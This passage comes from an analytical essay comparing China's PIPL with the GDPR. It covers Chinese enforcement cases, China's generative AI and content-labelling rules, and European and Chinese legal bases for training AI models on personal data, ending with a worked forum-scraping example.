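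The rule on organisations abroad is the best evidence of copying. Its wording first appeared in the Commission's 2012 proposal for the GDPR, and Li and Chen found nothing like it in Chinese legislation before the first official draft of the PIPL in 2020. The shared principles are much weaker evidence, because many of them go back to the OECD's 1980 guidelines.

Courts have sometimes interpreted the shared terms in similar ways. The Guangzhou Internet Court and the EU's Court of Justice both held that a number identifying a vehicle is not in principle personal data. The Chinese court stressed how hard it would be in practice to identify a person by combining the number with other data, while the European court asked whether someone was reasonably likely to be able to do so.

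Li and Chen think the PIPL's separate section on state bodies differs less from the GDPR on paper than it seems to, since it deals mainly with legal authority, notice and local storage. But according to EU Cyber Direct's *Data protection in China*, the section gives state bodies wide discretion as long as they pursue their statutory aims.

The difference in regulators matters more. The GDPR and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights require data protection authorities to be independent of government. The CAC is both a government agency and an office of the Communist Party. It shares enforcement with the industry ministry, the market regulator and bodies such as the central bank, and it controls the main routes for sending data abroad. Companies that export large amounts of data need a CAC security assessment, which considers risks to national security as well as to individuals. Others can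 use certification or a standard contract on the CAC's terms.

Li and Chen infer from this pattern that China borrowed strategically. They argue that none of the borrowed parts interferes with state security, and that China changed the parts that might have. They admit that they had to piece together scattered evidence because China restricts access to its legislative documents. The pattern is consistent with a deliberate plan, but it would also be expected if scholars drafted the rules for companies and security officials later insisted on their own.

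### Cyber sovereignty and the courts

Li and Chen predict that cyber sovereignty will come to govern how China interprets and enforces the PIPL, so the EU's influence will prove temporary. They call this "asteroid capture", after the way a planet can capture a passing asteroid as a moon. They expect it because personal information has a low legal status and must compete with economic growth and state security, because the authorities prefer to punish companies themselves rather than help individuals make claims, and because the PIPL overlaps with the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law of 2021.

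The CAC had given little guidance on individual rights, so the courts had to work out what those rights mean. In a case against the online retailer Vipshop, a Guangzhou court clarified what the right of access covers and when people can use it. In the Hangzhou Safari Park case, an annual pass holder sued after the park switched to face recognition at its gates, and the court ordered the park to delete his data. That dispute began before the PIPL took effect, so the court relied on older law.

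Individuals can therefore sue companies, but such cases rarely reach the higher courts, where a ruling could have national influence. People seldom sue public bodies over their data. Li and Chen also find that courts are tolerant of businesses when their interests conflict with individual rights. The two cases they cite for this date from 2019, which makes them poor evidence of how judges apply a law that took effect in 2021.

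### What would count against the theory?

Li and Chen do not say what evidence would refute their theory. They place the capture in the "mid and long terms" and allow for some further convergence with Europe before then. They explained China's relaxation of its data-export rules in March 2024 as another case of selective alignment, which served economic recovery and diplomacy. If both strict and relaxed export rules are signs of cyber sovereignty, no change in those rules can test the theory.

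An independent regulator, a constitutional right to data protection or a series of successful lawsuits against state bodies would count against Li and Chen's theory. So would enforcement that mostly dealt with ordinary harm to individuals and had little to do with security. The best test of the claim of strategic borrowing would be drafting records that showed why officials chose the European model. Li and Chen also suggest that their theory could explain data protection laws in other non-Western countries, but they built it from China's history and examine no second case.

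The order of the stages is also a problem. The PIPL already included the government regulator and state controls on data exports when it passed, and cyber sovereignty had shaped the Cybersecurity Law five years earlier. On this evidence, China combined European rules for companies with state control from the beginning, rather than following Europe first and turning away later.

### The fines on Didi and CNKI

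Li and Chen argue that China enforces its law selectively. As evidence, they write that there had been "only one primary imposition of fines", on Didi, and that even this did not rest wholly on the PIPL. The CAC began investigating Didi in July 2021, just after the company listed in New York, reportedly against official advice. A year later, the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and two executives one million yuan each.

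Webster (2022), in *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses*, translated the decision and the CAC's answers to journalists. The CAC cited the PIPL, the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law. It listed 16 violations, including illegal collection of almost 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums and excessive collection of 107 million face-recognition records. It also reported national security findings but kept the details secret.

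Li and Chen are right that the fine did not rest on the PIPL alone, but the PIPL may account for most of it. In DigiChina's *Unpacking the DiDi Decision* (2022), Mingli Shi argues that the CAC based the decision mainly on privacy violations and relied on the PIPL's cap of 5% of annual turnover, since the other two laws had much lower limits. Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi's $1.2B Fines* (2022) puts the fine at more than 4% of Didi's revenue, which fits her reading. As Jamie Horsley notes in the DigiChina forum, the CAC never published its calculation.

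Li and Chen's claim that Didi was the only major case was already doubtful when they made it. On 1 September 2023 the CAC fined CNKI, China's largest academic database, 50 million yuan. Li and Chen posted their first version that December and revised it in June 2024, but neither version mentions CNKI. The claim may still be defensible because it uses the word "primary", and the Didi fine was 160 times as large. But the CNKI fine equalled the PIPL's fixed maximum for serious violations, which applies when the regulator does not use the turnover limit.

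The details of the CNKI case support Li and Chen's argument more than the omission weakens it. According to Global Times, the CAC found that 14 CNKI apps had collected personal information unnecessarily or without consent, and the regulator gave special weight to an earlier cybersecurity review. South China Morning Post's *China fines academic research database owner CNKI* reports that this review concerned the database's information on defence, telecommunications and major national projects. Times Higher Education's *Chinese academic database fined over privacy breaches* (2023) reports that scholars could not tell whether the motive was privacy or censorship. In both cases, the CAC punished privacy violations after an investigation that began with national security.

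### Enforcement up to 2026

More recent enforcement has been broader. Chinese authorities began a joint campaign on personal information in April 2026. By August they had told the makers of more than 4,000 apps and software components to fix problems and had penalised over 400 products, removing some from app stores, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on apps for infringement of personal information* (2026). Many of the problems were ordinary consumer matters, such as not letting users turn off personalised advertising.

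Xinhua's *China strengthens privacy protection as infringement cases revealed* (2026) reports that the campaign also targets companies that do not let people correct or delete their data. Li and Chen had described the authorities as neglecting individual rights. The authorities now enforce some of those rights, but through state inspections, the method Li and Chen expected.

*Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) describes a property company in Chongqing that used more than ten cameras to record customers' faces and stored over 5,000 pieces of facial data for marketing. The local regulator fined the company for failing to get separate consent. A European authority could have brought much the same case, and cyber sovereignty does little to explain it. However, a single case does not show how often the CAC acts on this kind of complaint.

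### Data exports and the amended Cybersecurity Law

China has loosened its data export rules but kept state control. A company now needs a security assessment if it has exported the data of at least a million people, or sensitive data on at least 10,000, since 1 January of the current year. The March 2024 rules exempt transfers necessary for a contract with the person, such as a hotel or flight booking. According to Freshfields (2024), a free-trade zone in Shanghai published lists in May 2024 of data that companies could export freely.

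Su and Zhang analysed China's central legislation from 2016 to 2024 and described a regime that combines claims of sovereignty with "selective openness". According to research they cite, Western governments are moving towards China's emphasis on sovereignty. If so, the two systems could become more alike in an area where Li and Chen expected them to remain different.

The state still punishes companies that bypass its checks. In June 2026 the Shanghai branch of the CAC announced that it had fined the travel company Ctrip 10 million yuan (less than $1.5 million) for exporting personal information without meeting the assessment requirements. China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026) calls this the highest fine so far for breaking the export rules. The regulator relied on the PIPL and did not reveal what data Ctrip had exported. The fine was small for a company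 of Ctrip's size. A month later the competition regulator imposed a total penalty of 5.179 billion yuan on Ctrip's parent for abusing its market position, according to People's Daily's *Chinese regulator fines Ctrip operator for monopoly abuses* (2026).

The amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is more closely coordinated with the PIPL and the Data Security Law (Chambers, *Data Protection & Privacy 2026 Comparisons*, 2026). This fits Li and Chen's view that China treats data protection as part of security law. They were not really forecasting the change, however, because they knew that in 2022 the government had proposed amendments to harmonise the laws.

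### Other explanations

Much of Li and Chen's third stage comes from Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese technology policy. They cite him for the view that Chinese data protection has cybersecurity as a separate objective, alongside protecting people and letting data flow. Mark Jia, a legal scholar, explains that an authoritarian state would want a privacy law because it can gain legitimacy by protecting citizens from companies and criminals while continuing its own surveillance. Li and Chen contribute a history of how the PIPL came about and a reason why China turned to the GDPR after trying other kinds of law, neither of which depends on the asteroid metaphor.

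Aston's record of *From Brussels Effect to Gravity Assists* lists 23 citations, but no published reply seems to test its theory directly. Su and Zhang, for example, cite the paper only for the point that Chinese law drew on the GDPR.

In *Same text, different meaning*, Ding and colleagues (2025) offer a rival explanation for why the two laws work differently. They argue that Chinese legislation, court practice and public concerns have produced a distinct idea of risk, which centres on large numbers of people, economic loss and threats from third parties. This idea of risk explains much of the everyday enforcement better than cyber sovereignty does. Chinese police solved more than 40,000 cases of personal-information crime between 2020 and 2024, and some of the ten cases they publicised in August 2026 involved gangs that sold verified accounts to fraudsters and money launderers. Cyber sovereignty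 better explains the Didi case and the export controls, so each explanation may describe a different part of the same system.

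## Chinese rules on generative AI and the use of personal data to train models

Li has published little in English on China's AI rules. The main piece is *The Authentication and Governance of AI Generated Content*, an article on labelling that he wrote with Luo Jiakun of the University of Hong Kong. It appeared in *Global AI Innovative Governance* (2026), a series from CGAIG, a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai. With three other co-authors, Li has also studied how regulators, mostly European, treat the use of personal data to train AI models.

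### What China regulates

China has no general AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* explains that broader statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law and the PIPL, apply to AI. A 2025 amendment added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The CAC and other ministries set the detailed duties in separate rules for different kinds of service.

The Interim Measures, in force since 15 August 2023, cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not cover a company that develops a model without offering it to the public. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and keep their services from producing prohibited content, such as calls to overthrow the state. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report the matter.

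Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which can include almost any popular chatbot, also need a security assessment and must file details of their algorithms with the CAC. Technical guidance from February 2024 suggests what the assessment involves. Developers sample each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. They also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable.

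Article 7 of the Interim Measures requires providers training models to use data and models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and get consent to use personal information unless the law gives them another ground. Long, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, warn that China has no clear general copyright exception for text and data mining, so developers cannot assume that they may train on protected works.

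The newest rules cover AI services that imitate people, such as companion chatbots, and took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026). A provider needs a security assessment when it launches a service, makes major technical changes, or reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers training data and the protection of children and the elderly, according to the University of Cologne's *Regulation of AI*. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (under $30,000), even when a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm, but regulators can also suspend the service.

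Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that these rules mostly help companies. The rules could easily hold the industry back, because a start-up has to pass an assessment before it has any customers and is answerable for output it cannot fully predict. But in Zhang's view, they signal that the state wants the industry to grow and help to coordinate the people involved, while giving the public little protection. She expects this leniency to give Chinese companies a short-term advantage, at the risk of serious accidents later.

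The drafting of the Interim Measures supports Zhang's argument. The April 2023 draft required providers to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, while the final text requires them only to take effective measures to improve it. Her argument is less convincing on political content, where the duties are strict and the state has strong reasons to enforce them.

### Li and Luo on labelling

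China's rules for labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025. The CAC released them that March with a mandatory technical standard, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025). The rules require a label that people can see or hear, such as a line of text on a picture, and a hidden label in the file's metadata, the information stored alongside the content. Li and Luo call this the world's first mandatory labelling regime for AI content.

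They start from a conflict between research and regulation. AI researchers have tried for decades to make machine output indistinguishable from human work, and the closer they get, the more regulators need to make it visible where a machine was used. One of their examples is weak. To show the danger of synthetic text in official documents, they describe several Chinese courts that cited a nonexistent law, but by their own account staff had copied an unchecked template from the internet, which does not show that AI was involved.

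Li and Luo compare four ways to identify AI content:

| Technique | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Detection afterwards | Software looks for statistical traces of machine output | Light rewriting, translation or cropping can remove the traces |
| Retrieval | The developer stores everything its model produces and searches it for a match | High cost and a risk to users' privacy |
| Metadata | The generator attaches a record of origin to the file | Screenshots and format changes can strip the record |
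| Watermarking | The generator builds a hidden pattern into the content | Companies use different patterns, and text needs other methods than images |

A text watermark can work by dividing a model's vocabulary into two lists and making the model favour words on one of them. Readers don't notice, but software with access to the lists can count the favoured words in a long text to tell whether a machine probably wrote it.

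None of this stops a determined person from running an open model at home and deleting the code that adds the label. Labels can also threaten privacy. A record of the model and provider reveals little about anyone, but one that includes the user, device or location could be used to track people across platforms.

Li and Luo find that countries disagree about when AI-generated content must be labelled and who is responsible for labelling it. China requires a visible label on any such content that might mislead the public, and places duties on AI providers, the platforms that distribute the content, and users. The AI Act requires providers to put a machine-readable mark on all AI output, but requires visible disclosure only for deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest. The draft EU code also makes allowances for art and satire, which China's rules do not.

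Li and Luo end the article by arguing that the Brussels Effect is weakening because the EU was slow to work out its labelling rules and then proposed postponing other parts of the AI Act. They advise China to promote its own rules through UN bodies, international standards, trade agreements and the overseas products of Chinese platforms. Li's article with Chen, by contrast, described how China had borrowed from Europe.

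This is advocacy, in a series whose stated aims include advancing "a Chinese approach to AI governance". Its technical half undermines its conclusion. China's hidden label relies mainly on metadata, which Li and Luo say a screenshot can remove. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* reports that after ten months of enforcement, unlabelled AI videos were still circulating on major Chinese platforms, platforms were wrongly flagging human work as AI, and tools for removing watermarks were thriving. Li and Luo acknowledge that labels are easy to remove and that platforms apply the rules unevenly, but they treat these problems as useful feedback. They also don't name any country that has copied China's rules.

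At a conference in Shanghai, Li himself made a more modest call for cooperation across borders and platforms, without proposing that China lead it (*AI-Generated Content Authentication Requires Cross-Border, Cross-Platform Cooperation on Content Labelling*, 2026).

### Nineteen guidelines on training data

Developers often train AI models on text about real people. In *How the Legal Basis for AI Training is Framed* (*International Data Privacy Law*, March 2026), Li, Yueming Zhang, Qingqing Zheng and Aolan Li examine what data protection law requires of this training. According to PPC Land's *GDPR's AI training legal battle* (2026), they compared 19 guidelines from 2020 to 2024 and a series of enforcement cases.

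A private company in Europe has two realistic options, consent or legitimate interest. Consent is hard to get from millions of strangers, and anyone who gives it can withdraw it after the company has trained the model. Legitimate interest requires the company to pass three tests:

1. It must have a genuine and lawful interest.
2. It must need the personal data to pursue that interest.
3. The rights and interests of the people concerned must not override its own.

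Developers in the EU rely on this basis more than any other, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). All 19 guidelines recognise it, but the four authors find less agreement as the questions become more practical.

Regulators agree most about letting people opt out. They partly agree that a company should consider whether people would expect it to train models on their data, and that people expect this less from a company they have never dealt with. They disagree most about how much data a developer needs and whether it needs to scrape the web (copy pages automatically and in bulk). The UK regulator, the ICO, first considered the alternatives to large-scale scraping impractical, but later told developers to justify their choice of method.

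Safeguards are just as unsettled. Many guidelines mention techniques such as differential privacy, which adds statistical noise so that a model reveals less about any one person, but few require them or examine how well they work. The authors conclude that legitimate interest risks becoming "little more than a formality".

European authorities wrote most of the 19 documents in the sample, which range from detailed guidance to a blog post. Agreement among them is good evidence of what European regulators think, but weaker evidence of a global consensus.

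### OpenAI in Italy and Meta in Brazil

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, suspended ChatGPT at the start of April 2023. OpenAI revised its privacy policy, added age checks and clarified its legal bases, and the service returned by the end of the month. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a public information campaign. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a proper legal basis. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

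In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop using personal data to train AI and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais (about €8,400) a day. Meta reduced the steps for filing an objection from eight to three, simplified the form and promised to leave people under 18 out of its training data. The ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August.

These cases partly support the charge of formality. Neither regulator ruled out training AI under legitimate interest altogether, and PPC Land reports that the Garante weakened its early demands about false statements in ChatGPT's answers. But Brazil's intervention changed which data Meta could use, and it took less than two months. Italy took 21 months to impose a fine, long after the training it objected to.

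### What the four authors asked Europe's regulators to do

In late 2024 the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of national authorities, consulted the public on new guidelines about legitimate interest. In *Submission to the European Data Protection Board’s Public Consultation*, the same four scholars (Li, Li and colleagues) object that the draft had no section on AI training and propose what one should contain.

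They want the Board to confirm that legitimate interest can cover AI training if companies adopt safeguards that auditors check. The EU's Court of Justice had just accepted that a commercial interest can be legitimate, which removed the main objection in principle. They also see good reasons to think a company need not try consent first. But they want developers to list their purposes at every stage, from training to deployment, because no one can tell which data is necessary for a vague aim such as "innovation".

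The submission points out that companies often collected the data years before they announced any plan to train AI on it, so someone who shared a photograph with friends in 2015 could hardly have expected it to be used that way. It acknowledges that there is little research on what ordinary people expect.

They also criticise the data protection authority of Baden-Württemberg, in Germany, for describing training as low-risk. Models can memorise personal data and reproduce it later, and they can generate false claims about real people. Later research supports the point about memorisation. PPC Land cites a 2025 University of Tübingen study that found that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training data word for word.

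The submission is weakest on opting out, which it calls a "must-have". It claims that AI developers are increasingly offering the option, but its appendix lists 18 AI companies and products, 11 of which gave users no choice. The list also covers only the choices offered to people who use these services. People whose posts a developer scraped may have no account with that developer, and so no settings to change, and may not know that it has their data.

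The submission does not mention that Li had only just left ByteDance, which would benefit if the Board accepted legitimate interest. The appendix does not favour the company, though, since two of its AI products, Cici and Coze, are among the 11. The submission also says that the Brazilian case against Meta sidelined the risks to children, although Meta had promised that August to exclude minors' data.

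### The Board's answer

The Board issued an opinion in December 2024, though the Irish regulator had requested it before the consultation began. The Board set out how authorities should assess legitimate interest when a company develops or deploys a model, and accepted that legitimate interest can be a valid basis (EDPB, 2024).

On 7 July 2026 the Board approved draft guidelines on web scraping for generative AI, Hengesbaugh reports in *Thought for the week*. They come close to what the four authors had wanted. According to Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web*, the draft treats legitimate interest as the most likely legal basis and almost rules out consent. It adds that "the bar remains high". A developer that buys a scraped dataset is responsible for its own use of it, as Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) explains, so it cannot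 rely on its supplier to establish the legal basis.

If the final guidelines keep that standard, the written rules will make legitimate interest more than a formality. Its effect in practice depends on national authorities, and the 2026 paper found that they seldom punish developers for collecting too much data.

The European Commission has proposed settling part of the question by statute. Its Digital Omnibus of November 2025 would add Article 88c to the GDPR, recognising AI training as a possible legitimate interest and giving people an unconditional right to object. This proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026. By March 2026, Estonia, France, Austria and Slovenia had opposed changing the GDPR, while Germany had asked for wider exemptions for AI training, according to PPC Land.

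### Scraping a forum under European and Chinese law

Suppose a developer copies ten million posts from a public forum to train a chatbot. One user has written restaurant reviews under her real name, a post about her depression and another about her brother's epilepsy.

Under the GDPR, the developer probably passes the first test, because building a chatbot to sell is a lawful commercial interest. In its guidance *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests*, the French regulator CNIL distinguishes this interest (the wider benefit the company seeks) from the purpose (the specific reason it uses the data).

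Necessity is harder to show, because training a chatbot requires examples of how people write but rarely requires knowing who wrote them. If the developer could remove names, skip health forums or buy licensed text and still build a good model, it would struggle to justify copying everything.

In the balancing test, it helps the developer that the reviews are fairly harmless and that the reviewer meant strangers to read them. But she has no relationship with the developer and probably did not expect her reviews to be used to train a model. Filters, clear notice and time to object before training would help the developer's case.

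Using the health posts also requires a specific exception, because Article 9 of the GDPR otherwise prohibits the use of health data. One exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. That might cover the post about her depression, but not the one about her brother, because he didn't publish it himself.

Li's submission deals only with European law. In China, Article 13 of the PIPL lists the legal bases for processing personal data: consent, necessity for a contract or for managing staff, legal duties, emergencies, news reporting in the public interest, information that is already public, and other cases set by laws or administrative regulations. Unlike European law, it has no general legitimate interest basis, so the developer cannot argue that its chatbot's benefits justify the intrusion. The developer has to rely on the posts being public.

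Article 27 allows a developer to use, "within a reasonable scope", information that people have disclosed themselves or that someone else has lawfully disclosed. The developer must stop if the person clearly refuses, and needs consent if the use would have a major effect on that person's rights. The law does not specify whether training a commercial chatbot is within a reasonable scope.

Article 7 of the Interim Measures does not solve this problem, because it still requires the developer to have consent or another ground in law, and the Measures, as a ministry rule, rank too low to create a new legal basis under Article 13. Article 7 also requires the data to have a lawful source, and data that the developer obtained by breaking through the forum's technical barriers would hardly meet that condition.

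| Data | GDPR | PIPL |
|---|---|---|
| Her restaurant reviews | Legitimate interest is possible with safeguards | Allowed if training is within a reasonable scope and she has not refused |
| Her post about depression | Also needs an Article 9 exception, perhaps that she made it public | Sensitive information, so separate consent is the safe course |
| Her post about her brother | Probably unlawful without his consent | Probably needs his separate consent |
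| Her private chats with the finished chatbot | Legitimate interest is arguable for ordinary data | Consent in most cases, because the chats are not public |

The PIPL is therefore stricter than the GDPR about private data, but may be easier to satisfy for ordinary public posts. If the EU adopted Article 88c, the forum user could then object under either law without giving a reason, though she would still have to find out that the developer had copied her posts.
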